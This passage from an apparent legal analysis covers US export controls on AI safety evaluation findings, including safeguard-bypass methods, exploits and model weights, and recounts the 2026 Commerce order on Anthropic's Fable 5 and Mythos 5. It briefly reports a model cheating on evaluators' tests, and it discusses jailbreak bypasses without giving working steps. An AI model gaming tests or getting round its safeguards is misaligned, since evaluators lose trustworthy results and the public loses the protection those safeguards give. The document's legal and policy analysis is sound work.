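A developer may want to remove material because it is dangerous, even if it contains no company secrets. Anthropic removed one passage from the public version of its own sabotage risk report for "public safety reasons". METR saw the original and agreed that publishing the passage would have had a downside for Anthropic without telling the public much more about the risk. If Anthropic could make the same cut in an outsider's report, it would be restricting someone else's research.

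None of the reviews permitted by BIS's section 734.8 covers a developer's search for dangerous content. Paragraph (b) requires the researchers to be free to publish "without restriction", whatever the reason for the restriction, so letting the developer veto content for safety reasons probably removes the exclusion for anything it could cut. In a report on how to defeat a model's safeguards, that might be nearly everything of interest. A developer could argue that paragraph (c) mentions only restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons, and that stopping ordinary criminals from copying an attack is neither, but paragraph (b) is a separate requirement.

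A review for accuracy raises the same problem. The evaluator remains free to publish if OpenAI can only point out mistakes, but not if it can refuse permission until she changes a conclusion it considers wrong.

An evaluator can still get advice about whether publishing something would be dangerous. The developer can read the draft and urge her to leave something out, as long as she decides what to publish. She can also voluntarily submit the work to the US government for review, though the work's export status during that review is unclear.

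### What happens to a withheld appendix

Suppose no contract restricts the evaluator, but she chooses to publish how often the model's safeguards failed and leave out the prompts that defeated them. Many evaluators would consider this responsible. According to the AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute favours maximum transparency but accepts "selective disclosure", which means withholding details such as weapons-related datasets and methods for defeating safeguards. Participants in a separate discussion that the AI Security Institute summarised thought it was still an open question what to share.

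Deciding to withhold technology brings it under the EAR, so the appendix becomes subject to the regulations while the published report stays outside them. On Monday she could explain the prompts to her Canadian colleague without checking the control list. If she decides on Tuesday to keep them secret permanently, then on Wednesday she has to check whether a list entry or another rule requires a licence before she explains them to the colleague or emails the appendix to the UK institute.

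A short delay should not count as a decision to keep the prompts restricted. If she plans to publish them in three months, after the developer has had time to fix the weakness, she still intends to publish them and nobody can stop her. Her position is weaker if she plans to publish them "when it is safe", with no idea when that might be. BIS does not appear to have said how long a voluntary delay can last, so she should write down a date.

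Evaluators also withhold material simply to keep their tests useful. OpenAI's playbook recommends private or newly written tasks where possible, because public ones may have been in a model's training data and the model may have memorised the answers. Read strictly, the rule on withheld results also applies to any technology in test questions that evaluators keep private. This could matter for detailed expert answers about growing a dangerous virus, which might contain listed technology, but it hardly matters for ordinary programming puzzles.

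### One evaluation under three agreements

The evaluator in California has found a short series of prompts that bypasses an unreleased model's safeguards. We assume that her testing is research, that the method is technology, and that her nonprofit has no government funding. The developer has given her access to the model and a confidential description of its safety filter. Her Canadian colleague works for the same nonprofit, and all three agreements allow her to discuss the project with him, so the only question is whether export law does too.

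1. **The developer must approve any publication, and its confidential information includes the model's outputs and her findings.** The exclusion does not apply, and the method is subject to the EAR from the moment she discovers it. Before telling her colleague, she has to check whether the disclosure needs a licence. If the developer later approves a paper that gives only the failure rate, the method itself remains subject to the EAR.
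2. **She may publish everything except the developer's supplied secrets, but only after the model's release.** The exclusion does not apply during the embargo. It returns on release day for everything she is then free to publish and has not chosen to withhold. But the developer might cancel the model, in which case the embargo would never end. The agreement should therefore include a final date after which she may publish whether or not the model is out.
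3. **The developer may remove only the secrets it supplied, and she decides everything else.** The exclusion probably applies from the start, so she can tell her colleague about the method immediately. She still can't assume that she may show him the description of the filter, because that came from the developer and did not arise from her research.

A developer may reasonably dislike the third agreement, because it can't stop the researcher from publishing a working attack before it has fixed the weakness. It can ask her to wait and give its reasons, but to preserve the exclusion it has to accept that she may refuse. It also can't treat the model's outputs as its own secrets. If the developer "furnished" the outputs because they came from its servers, as a lawyer might argue, it could censor almost any finding.

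BIS has not approved any standard wording for these agreements. A clause along the following lines should preserve the exclusion for research that qualifies:

> **Publication of results**
>
> 1. The Developer sponsors this research by providing access to the Model. The Evaluator may publish any result of the research and may discuss unpublished results with others. Results include prompts, model outputs, methods, scores and conclusions.
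> 2. "Supplied Information" means non-public information that the Developer gives the Evaluator in writing and marks as confidential. It does not include model outputs or anything the Evaluator learns by testing the Model. The Evaluator will not disclose Supplied Information.
> 3. The Evaluator will send the Developer each manuscript 30 days before publication, solely so that the Developer can identify Supplied Information that the manuscript would inadvertently reveal. The Evaluator will remove that information. If the Developer does not reply within 30 days, the Evaluator may publish.
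> 4. The Developer may comment on accuracy or safety and may ask the Evaluator to delay publication or omit material. The Evaluator alone will decide whether to do so.
> 5. The Developer will not restrict who takes part in the research, or who receives its results, on the basis of citizenship or nationality.
> 6. These terms replace any other agreement or understanding between the parties, written or oral, that would restrict publication of the results.

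## Which evaluation findings would be controlled without the exclusion

Most ordinary evaluation reports would need no licence for most recipients, even without the exclusion. The control list covers information mainly when it helps someone make or use a listed item, and no entry appears to cover AI safety scores, descriptions of unsafe behaviour or ways around a model's safeguards. The exceptions are some know-how for attacking computers, guidance on producing listed pathogens and chemicals, military and nuclear information, and a few testing tools.

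"Most recipients" leaves out the people and uses that the EAR restrict even for unlisted items.

### From technology to controlled technology

Information counts as technology under the EAR only if someone needs it to make or use an item. A model can be an item, so instructions for running one or repairing its filters could qualify. But qualifying only makes them subject to the EAR. An entry on the control list usually applies only if the technology is "required" for something on the list, under a rule reproduced in the University of Washington's *General Technology Note*.

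BIS's *Definitions of Terms* limits "required" to the portion of the technology that is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the controlled performance, characteristic or function. In BIS's example, a product is controlled only if it runs at 400 MHz or more. Methods A, B and C let a factory make products that run at up to 399 MHz, and adding D and E lets it make products that run at 400 MHz or more. Only D and E are "required", even though the factory uses all five methods to make the controlled product.

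Suppose a model gives a tester a long answer about producing a listed pathogen. Advice on keeping a laboratory clean is like methods A to C, because it works equally well for harmless organisms. A step that matters only for the listed pathogen is like methods D and E. A long and alarming answer may therefore contain little or no controlled technology.

However, the contribution doesn't have to be large. Where an entry describes a function instead of a number, BIS uses the ordinary dictionary meaning. In its military aircraft example, any technology peculiar to making an aircraft "for military use" counts, "regardless of significance".

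BIS defines "use" as operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. Because "and" joins these activities, instructions that cover only operation may not be "use" technology unless the relevant entry mentions operation.

### Scores, unsafe behaviour and ways around safeguards

Benchmark scores and most descriptions of unsafe behaviour are not technology. OpenAI's right to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol may have taken the report outside the exclusion, but the statement that the model cheated on METR's tests still wouldn't have been technology. An explanation of why a model cheats could be technology if it shows a developer how to train one that doesn't. It would then be EAR99, because no entry appears to cover methods of training AI models.

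A method of bypassing safeguards is a better candidate for control, because it is information about how to operate the model in a particular way. But the model isn't on the list, so the method is probably EAR99 too. To control the method, an official would have to connect it to something on the list.

One possible category is "intrusion software". *Commerce Department Issues Long Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity Hacking Tools*, by the law firm Wiley, gives the definition as software that is designed to avoid monitoring tools or defeat a computer's protective countermeasures, and that also extracts or modifies data or changes the normal path of a program. A bypass defeats a safeguard in the everyday sense, but a prompt is ordinarily text, not a program, and the model keeps running the same program when it gives a different answer. Even if the prompt did count as intrusion software, the list does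 not control intrusion software itself.

An official could also focus on what the model produces once its safeguards are off. The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) that the definition of technology "arguably sweeps in" outputs that could enable cyberattacks. This argument is good for an output that explains a working attack, but weaker for the prompt that produced it, which contains none of that information. The rule on sharing passwords doesn't cover the prompt because it applies only to encrypted technology, and a safety filter is not encryption.

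So the evaluator in California could probably tell her Canadian colleague how to bypass the safeguards, even under the contract that gave the developer a veto over publication. The government could change that quickly. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) suggests that BIS could use a temporary list entry for AI models of concern. The Commerce Department can also send an order to a specific company, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026 after a reported bypass.

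### Software flaws and attack code

The entries most relevant to AI testing come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members agreed in 2013 to control tools for intrusion software. BIS proposed an American version in May 2015. According to the law firm Akin Gump's *U.S. Department of Commerce Implements New Export Controls*, more than 300 public comments argued that the proposal was too broad and would undermine legitimate security work. BIS returned to Wassenaar in 2016 and 2017 to renegotiate the controls, then issued an interim rule in October 2021 and amended it in May 2022.

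The rule controls the tools for building and delivering attacks, and the know-how for writing them, but not the attacks themselves:

- **4A005 and 4D004** cover equipment and software specially designed or modified to generate, command and control, or deliver intrusion software.
- **4E001.a** covers technology for developing, producing or using those tools.
- **4E001.c** covers technology for developing intrusion software.

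BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirms that an unpublished, working exploit is not one of the rule's "cybersecurity items". Such an exploit is ordinarily EAR99, though the ITAR may cover a military offensive exploit. An evaluator can therefore send a foreign colleague the attack code as an unlisted item, even though an unpublished explanation of how to write it may be listed technology.

#### The carve-outs

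Two exceptions keep security researchers from needing a licence every time they report a problem. Entry 4E001 does not apply to "vulnerability disclosure", which means reporting a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the fix, or analysing it with them, so that it can be resolved. The entry also does not apply to "cyber incident response", which covers exchanging information about an actual incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. According to BIS, technology shared for either purpose is likely to be EAR99.

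Suppose a model under test finds an unknown flaw in an email program made by a Finnish company and writes a working attack. The evaluator can explain the flaw and the attack to the Finnish company without a licence. But if she explains the attack to the AI developer's London office just to show what the model can do, this may not be vulnerability disclosure, since the developer can't fix the email program. It would be different if the flaw were in the developer's own test environment.

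The exceptions to 4E001 cover technology but not software, so she needs some other permission to send the Finnish company a program that falls under 4D004.

#### Who can receive the rest

That permission is usually a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE). It applies to listed tools as well as know-how. It isn't needed for Canada, because the cyber controls apply to every destination except Canada, as Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) explains. For other countries, the answer depends on who the recipient is and sometimes on where they are. Under the current text in eCFR's *Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE)*, an evaluator who wanted to share listed know-how for reasons other than disclosure or incident response would get these results:

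| Recipient | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| The Canadian colleague in California | No, because the control does not apply to Canada |
| The UK AI Security Institute | No, because ACE covers British government bodies |
| A Chinese colleague on a work visa in California | No, unless the colleague is acting for the Chinese government |
| The same colleague after moving to a private laboratory in Beijing | Usually yes |
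| A Chinese government laboratory | Yes |
| An Iranian colleague on a work visa in California | Yes |

The rows about China show how much location can matter. ACE allows most deemed exports to Chinese nationals who don't work for their government. But an email to Beijing generally has to be for disclosure or incident response, or go to a favoured recipient, such as a bank, an insurer, a hospital or the subsidiary of an American company.

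ACE is never available if the evaluator knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer system without its owner's permission.

### Biological and chemical guidance

Without the exclusion, evaluators would have the most to lose in biology. The United States belongs to the Australia Group, whose members (42 countries on BIS's list) coordinate controls on pathogens, chemical precursors, production equipment and related technology. Entry 1E001 covers technology required for developing or producing many listed materials, including human, animal and plant pathogens and toxins. The licence requirement for technology about those pathogens and toxins applies to every country, including Canada.

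The evaluator could therefore explain a cyberattack to her Canadian colleague without a licence, but she might need one to show him part of a model's answer about a virus. If she were free to publish and the exclusion applied, she could share both with him without a licence.

The rules for technology about precursor chemicals and production equipment are looser. This technology can also be listed, but sharing it with Australia Group members generally requires no chemical or biological weapons licence, so the Canadian could usually see it.

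Much of what a model says about either subject comes from published papers and textbooks, and published information is outside the EAR however dangerous it is. BIS does not appear to have addressed AI outputs that combine published facts into a plan nobody has published. The individual facts would still be outside the EAR, but an official could reasonably treat a new method of combining them as unpublished technology. An evaluator who can't find the method in the literature should assume that it might be listed.

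Accuracy also matters, because instructions that don't work are hardly "necessary" for producing anything. But an evaluator can't assume the instructions don't work without having them checked. The experts' marking key is more likely than the model's answer to contain controlled technology, because someone has made sure it is correct.

None of this affects a report that gives only the number of questions the model answered correctly, or the finding that its help would have saved a novice three weeks.

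### Military and nuclear information

The ITAR cover "technical data", mainly information required to design, produce, operate, repair or modify a defence article. They exclude information in the public domain and general scientific and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. A model's explanation of how wings produce lift is therefore not technical data, but its unpublished design for part of a military missile's guidance system probably would be. The Munitions List also includes certain chemical and biological agents, so a finding about turning a listed agent into a weapon could be technical data under the ITAR rather than technology under the EAR.

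This would matter to the evaluator because the ITAR take precedence over the EAR and have no equivalent of EAR99. She would need the State Department's approval or an ITAR exemption to show the missile design to her Canadian colleague. A nonprofit can't use the ITAR's version of the fundamental research exclusion, so better publication terms wouldn't help her.

A finding doesn't become technical data just because armed forces might care about it. Under a note to BIS's definition of "required", unclassified technology remains under the EAR if it is required for an item subject to the EAR and the Munitions List does not specifically name the technology. This holds even when the item is a component for a military aircraft. By the same reasoning, a flaw in an ordinary email program is not technical data just because the army uses the program.

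The Energy Department has a rule on foreign nuclear programmes, and the EAR cover some equipment with both nuclear and civilian uses. Information about designing nuclear weapons can be secret by statute, whoever produces it, so an export licence would not be enough to let an evaluator release it.

### Test software

Software that puts questions to a model and marks the answers is EAR99 unless it has a listed function, such as certain kinds of encryption. Software for hacking tests may fall under 4D004 if a team builds it specifically so that a model can launch attacks and control the computers it breaks into, even if the team uses it only on a practice network.

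A general tool that is also useful for such tests has a better chance of being unlisted. BIS's definition of "specially designed" can exclude software if its developer made it for general purposes and did not know it was for use with a particular kind of item. The developer must be able to show this with documents from the time, such as design notes or contracts. A framework for running AI agents on any computer task might qualify, but a module added only to deliver exploits might not.

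Some attack tools also contain listed encryption functions. Law360 notes that these tools stay under the encryption rules instead, so the availability of ACE doesn't settle whether someone may export them.

### Model weights and entry 4E091

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy of the model without the developer's filters. Weights have been on the control list only once, under an entry that BIS never enforced.

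On 15 January 2025, BIS created the entry, 4E091, in *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. The entry covered unpublished weights of models trained with at least 10<sup>26</sup> computational operations. BIS admitted that computing power was only a proxy for what a model could do, and said it would consider better measures.

Exporting these weights would have required a licence for every destination. BIS would normally have approved applications for 18 allied countries and refused others. A licence exception would have allowed many exports to companies based in the allied countries if they met security conditions. The licence requirement did not apply to deemed exports to people employed by organisations headquartered in the United States or those countries, so a foreign colleague at the Californian nonprofit could have worked with the weights.

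The rule put no new restrictions on using a model over the internet, which is how most outside evaluators test one. BIS had long held that letting a foreigner use software on an American server was not an export if the person couldn't download it and received no code or controlled technology, as Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

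Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced plans to rescind and replace the rule. Jeffery Kessler, the under secretary in charge of BIS, told enforcement officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. But the entry remained in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General in November 2025 to decide whether the announcement was a rule.

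BIS formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule kept a few parts of the old one, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms that it removed 4E091. Unpublished weights are now probably EAR99 in most cases, although a developer's contract may still bar an evaluator from sending them anywhere.

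One possible exception is a model that an evaluator trains specifically to write exploits, which an official could classify under 4D004 as software "specially designed or modified" to generate intrusion software. A general-purpose model that also writes exploits fits that entry less well. BIS does not appear to have ruled on either case.

#### What happened to published weights

Entry 4E091 did not cover published weights, even if the model was as capable as a controlled one. It also exempted weights produced by further training a published model, up to 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or 25 percent of a specified training total, whichever was higher. Within that limit, an evaluator could have trained away a published model's safeguards and kept the new weights private without bringing them under the entry.

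Publishing one model could also have exempted others from control. The entry excluded any unpublished model trained with less computing than it would take to match the performance of the best published model. BIS intended to judge performance by a range of common benchmarks. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a better one was freely available. Benchmark scores, which are not themselves controlled, would therefore have helped determine which model weights were controlled.

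BIS gave practical reasons for not controlling published weights. It knew of no published model that had reached the computing threshold, and it thought the best published models were weaker than the best private ones. It also valued the access that published weights gave to small, independent groups studying safety. But it said its conclusion applied only "for now" and that the government would keep monitoring the risks.

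This wording suggests that BIS saw the freedom to publish weights as a policy it could reconsider. It already keeps some published encryption software and firearms files under the EAR, so it could try to add weights or the most dangerous kinds of evaluation finding to those exceptions.

### Likely status of each kind of finding

This table assumes that the finding is unpublished, the exclusion does not apply and no company-specific order covers it. "EAR99" means that most recipients need no licence.

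| Finding | Likely status | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Not technology, so outside the EAR | Adding details of how to make or use a listed item |
| Description of unsafe behaviour | Usually not technology; otherwise EAR99 | A new entry for AI models or training methods |
| Method of bypassing safeguards | EAR99 | A temporary list entry or a company-specific order |
| Working exploit code | EAR99 | A military offensive purpose, which could bring it under the ITAR |
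| Explanation of how to write an exploit | Possibly 4E001.c, but ACE covers many recipients and Canada needs no licence | Sharing it with the people who will fix the flaw, which usually makes it EAR99 |
| Guidance on producing a listed pathogen or toxin | 1E001 if peculiar to that agent, with a licence needed for every country | Leaving out everything except general laboratory technique |
| Guidance on producing listed precursor chemicals | Possibly listed, but generally no licence for Australia Group members | Adding details about a chemical weapon, which could bring it under the ITAR |
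| Design or operating details of a military item | ITAR technical data, with approval needed unless an exemption applies | Limiting it to general principles or public information |
| Nuclear weapons design | May be secret by statute | A government decision to declassify it |
| Test software | Usually EAR99 | Designing it to generate, control or deliver attacks, which could bring it under 4D004 |
| Model weights | Probably EAR99 since 19 November 2026 | A new entry, a company-specific order or, possibly, special training to write exploits |

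## The June 2026 export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone within hours. The department acted after learning that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards, a common kind of finding in model evaluations. It withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

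### The report and the shutdown

Mythos 5 went to selected partners, and Fable 5, a weaker version, went to the general public. Soon after Fable 5's release, an Amazon researcher found a bypass, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told senior officials about it, according to Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026). Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that other companies gave similar warnings. Officials were also worried about unauthorised Chinese access, according to Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic's Mythos model* (2026).

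The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the models might end up with military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to the Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. But he required a licence for every country and every foreign national, including Anthropic employees on work visas but not those with green cards.

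American customers lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The UK AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### Two accounts of the same finding

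Rozenshtein summarises the government's side as told by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar. In Sacks's account, a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government demonstrated the bypass, and officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model. Anthropic refused, and the administration reluctantly turned to export controls. Sacks thought the bypass was serious enough to make a cyber weapon operable. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in dealing with the problem. In October the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that Anthropic was under export controls within two hours of refusing to withdraw the model (Stan, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*, 2026).

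Anthropic thought the government had misunderstood a minor finding. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. The company had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few simple, already known software flaws. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without any bypass.

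Anthropic also pointed to its testing before release. The US government, the UK institute, private organisations and its own staff had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, and nobody had found a method that worked across a wide range of hacking tasks. The company expected people to find narrow bypasses, and relied on monitoring to catch those who used them. Anthropic argued that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no leading developer could release anything new.

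Neither side appears to have published the demonstration, so outsiders can't check how dangerous it was. Anthropic's account is incomplete because the company only inferred that the report it had reviewed was the one behind the order. It also based its judgment on the flaws the method had turned up so far, while officials may have been worried about what else the method could do. The government's account is even less complete, because officials called the bypass grave without publicly explaining what it let people do that they couldn't already do with other models.

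Anthropic and the government also describe the hours before the letter differently. In the government's version, the central event is Anthropic's refusal of a request to withdraw Fable, but Anthropic's statement does not mention such a request. Messages between them could settle this, but neither side seems to have released any.

### The partial release and the withdrawal

On 26 June, after two weeks of daily talks, Lutnick sent a second letter. He wrote that safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to have Mythos 5. Semafor reported that the partners were more than 100 American companies and government agencies. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* quotes the main provision, which removed the licence requirement for organisations listed in an annex, for their foreign employees and for Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept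 the right to change the list at any time.

He did not change the controls on Fable 5. Read literally, the letter let Anthropic's foreign staff return to Mythos 5, the stronger model, while they still needed a licence for Fable 5. Foreign governments were not on the list and had no date for regaining access to either model.

Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access the next day. He wrote on X that neither model now needed a licence for any export, "including deemed export or deemed reexport", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He acted after Anthropic had made three commitments, which Sobhan (2026) lists in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*:

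- to look for security risks and deal with them;
- to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- to report malicious activity to the government.

Lutnick warned that Commerce could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke these commitments or if circumstances changed. After the partial release, Axios noted that it was unclear how Anthropic had addressed the original concerns. The protocols do not appear to be public. If one of them lets officials block outside evaluators from publishing findings, and Anthropic includes that power in its access agreements, evaluators who sign will lose the fundamental research exclusion for any findings the officials could block.

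### The legal basis

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which BIS uses to tell a particular company that specified exports now need a licence. BIS does not publish these letters or ask for comments first, and the requirement applies as soon as the company receives one. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has sent them fairly regularly to chip companies to control sales to particular customers in China, often before issuing a wider public rule. Lutnick's letter was the first to cover every foreign national in the world.

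Lutnick cited two provisions. The first, 15 CFR 744.22(b), lets BIS require a licence for specific exports of "any item subject to the EAR" if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. The second, 50 USC 4817(b)(1), authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. It is part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statutory basis for the EAR.

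Section 744.22(b) would fit an order to keep the models away from a Chinese intelligence agency, but it is much harder to use against a Canadian programmer. The government could reply that diversion often goes through third countries, and that someone in Toronto can share an account with someone in Beijing. Officials did have a similar concern, because they thought Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company. But that would justify a letter about the partner or a few risky countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but calls the use of this provision for a worldwide requirement unprecedented.

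The second provision isn't limited to particular countries, but it has procedural requirements. In a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5”* (2026), four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process in section 4817(b)(2)(B) before treating the models as an emerging technology. If Commerce skipped a required step, the statute would be weak support for the order.

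Lutnick did not rely on 4E091, the unenforced entry for model weights. That entry would have done little to restrict customers who only used the models over the internet.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

Anthropic's customers never receive the model's weights. When someone in Toronto types a prompt, Anthropic's servers run the model and send back text. To justify the whole order, Commerce had to show that Anthropic exports something in this exchange.

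The text of the EAR mostly supports the view that access to Fable is not a deemed export. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a Fable user sees no source code, weights or design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites BIS's 2016 explanation that potential access to technology is not a release, because it reveals nothing. Mayer Brown also cites three BIS advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which treat remote use of software as outside export control if no technology or source code is transferred. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website at the end of June.

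The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate foreigners' remote use of items subject to the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. It would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had this power, so the vote is also decent evidence that the House thought BIS lacked it, though legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt.

The government's best argument is that some of the models' outputs may themselves be dangerous exports. If some outputs count as technology, as Rozenshtein suggests, a foreign intelligence officer who gets one doesn't need the weights. If the safeguards don't work, Anthropic can't tell in advance which conversations will produce such outputs, so Commerce could defend a ban on all foreign use as the only reliable way to stop them from reaching foreign users.

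Commerce could also cite distillation, in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. Enough access to a model may therefore give a competitor much of what it would gain by stealing it.

These arguments are stronger as claims about risk than as readings of the regulations. Harvard Law Review compares distillation to reverse engineering. A skilled programmer can sometimes recover source code from a compiled program, yet BIS does not treat showing a compiled program to a foreigner as a deemed export. The argument about outputs has a different problem, because Lutnick put the licence requirement on the two models and did not name any outputs, or any controlled items that the outputs would help someone make.

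Weights are different, because an Anthropic engineer on a work visa who can copy them has access to the model itself. Commerce therefore had a reasonable case for requiring a licence for some of Anthropic's foreign employees, but a poor one for ordinary customers. Judges might still have given Commerce some latitude because it claimed a threat to national security.

### Whether Fable 5 was already "published"

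Published software is outside the EAR, and Harvard Law Review suggests that this gave Anthropic a "plausible out", since the company had deployed Fable to hundreds of millions of people.

The suggestion doesn't work well for the model itself. Section 734.7 requires that people be free to pass the software on, but Fable's users received only its answers, not a copy of the software. The suggestion works even less well for Mythos 5, because only selected partners could use it.

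The argument would still be useful in reply to Commerce. If letting someone use Fable releases the model to that person, then Anthropic had released it to nearly anyone who wanted it, which looks a lot like publication. If using Fable doesn't release the model, Anthropic's ordinary foreign customers were not receiving an export. Commerce would have to argue that access counts as a release but not as publication. It could probably point to the restriction on redistributing the software, but this would draw attention to how little of the model a user receives.

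If someone posts one of Fable's answers on an open website, that normally publishes the answer, but not the model that wrote it.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

Anthropic complied with the order and did not sue, but its customer Legion LegalTech sued on 23 June in the federal district court in Washington, naming Lutnick among the defendants. Legion is a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, and its developers include Canadians working in Canada. It said it had lost its main development tool "instantaneously" and could not regain the ground it was losing to competitors, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026).

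Legion asked the court to cancel the order and planned to seek a preliminary injunction against it. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026) lists three statutes that Legion thought the government had exceeded: the Export Control Reform Act; the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions; and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the legal basis for many American sanctions.

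As part of its IEEPA claim, Legion argued that Fable and its outputs were "informational materials", which that act protects from control. But Lutnick had cited the Export Control Reform Act, which doesn't contain that protection. Legion's argument that using a hosted model is not a release was more direct.

No court ruled on the controls. Legion dropped its suit after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. Shutzer, one of Legion's lawyers, said the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question is still open, so the next company to receive such a letter will have no ruling to rely on.

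### What BIS told Congress

The four members of Congress had sent Lutnick twelve questions. They wanted to see the technical evaluations behind the order and to know who had prepared them. They also asked whether other public models had the same ability, whether Commerce had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem, and what would persuade the department to lift the controls.

Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some similar questions at a House hearing in July (S&P Global, 2026). He would neither confirm nor deny that Jassy had contacted the White House. He said the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of disseminating the model. He said this kind of assessment happened elsewhere in Commerce, and mentioned CAISI, the department's AI testing centre. He confirmed that the letter had not gone through interagency review and said none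 was required.

Kessler compared the letters with licence applications, which the State, Defense and Energy departments also review. The comparison fairly describes how is-informed letters usually work, but it does not address the members' point about section 4817, which has its own process for emerging technologies. In his reported answers, Kessler also did not identify the evaluation Commerce had used or explain why it had not sent similar letters about other companies' models with similar abilities.

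### What the order meant for research

The order controlled two models. In the public passages of his letter, Lutnick did not mention test scores, papers about the models or the report of the bypass. He addressed the letter to Anthropic, so it put no new duty on outside evaluators. If the evaluator in California had finished testing Fable on 11 June, she could have published her results on 13 June, or discussed them with her Canadian colleague, under the same rules as before.

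The evaluator could not have run another test, because the fundamental research exclusion does not entitle researchers to the tools they use. Even a university team that was free to publish everything lost access to Fable on 12 June, along with everyone else. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, the evaluator could have continued working while her Canadian colleague lost access. Rozenshtein observed that such controls could also keep foreign researchers at Anthropic away from the model whose safeguards they were supposed to repair.

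BIS could also send a letter about a finding, such as one ordering the evaluator not to explain her bypass method to any foreign national. But section 744.22(b) covers only items "subject to the EAR", and her method is not subject to the EAR if she is free to publish and her work counts as fundamental research. BIS might cite section 4817 instead, but section 734.8 would still exclude her method, and BIS ordinarily has to follow its own regulations until it amends them.

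Her position is much worse if the developer can veto publication. The method is then subject to the EAR, and even if it is only EAR99, a letter could impose a licence requirement immediately, because section 744.22(b) covers unlisted items too. BIS would have to find an unacceptable risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, but Lutnick made that finding about a product with hundreds of millions of users and published no evidence for it. For unlisted research results, protection from such letters may be the exclusion's greatest benefit. No letter about a research result has become public, but BIS keeps these letters private.

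A bare score is safe from section 744.22(b) under either contract, because it isn't technology.

Evaluators also have a stake in which theory of hosted access wins:

| What Commerce treats as the export | Foreign evaluator who uses the hosted model | Saved transcripts of a test |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Use of the running model | Needs a licence if BIS controls the model | Unaffected |
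| Outputs that contain technology | May need a licence, depending on what the model is likely to produce | Subject to the EAR if they contain technology, unless an exclusion applies |

The theory that a model's outputs can be technology is the government's best argument for controlling access. It would also affect research records most directly, because an evaluator's transcripts consist of outputs. If an answer explaining an attack is technology when a customer in London receives it from Fable, it is also technology when an evaluator emails someone there a transcript containing it.

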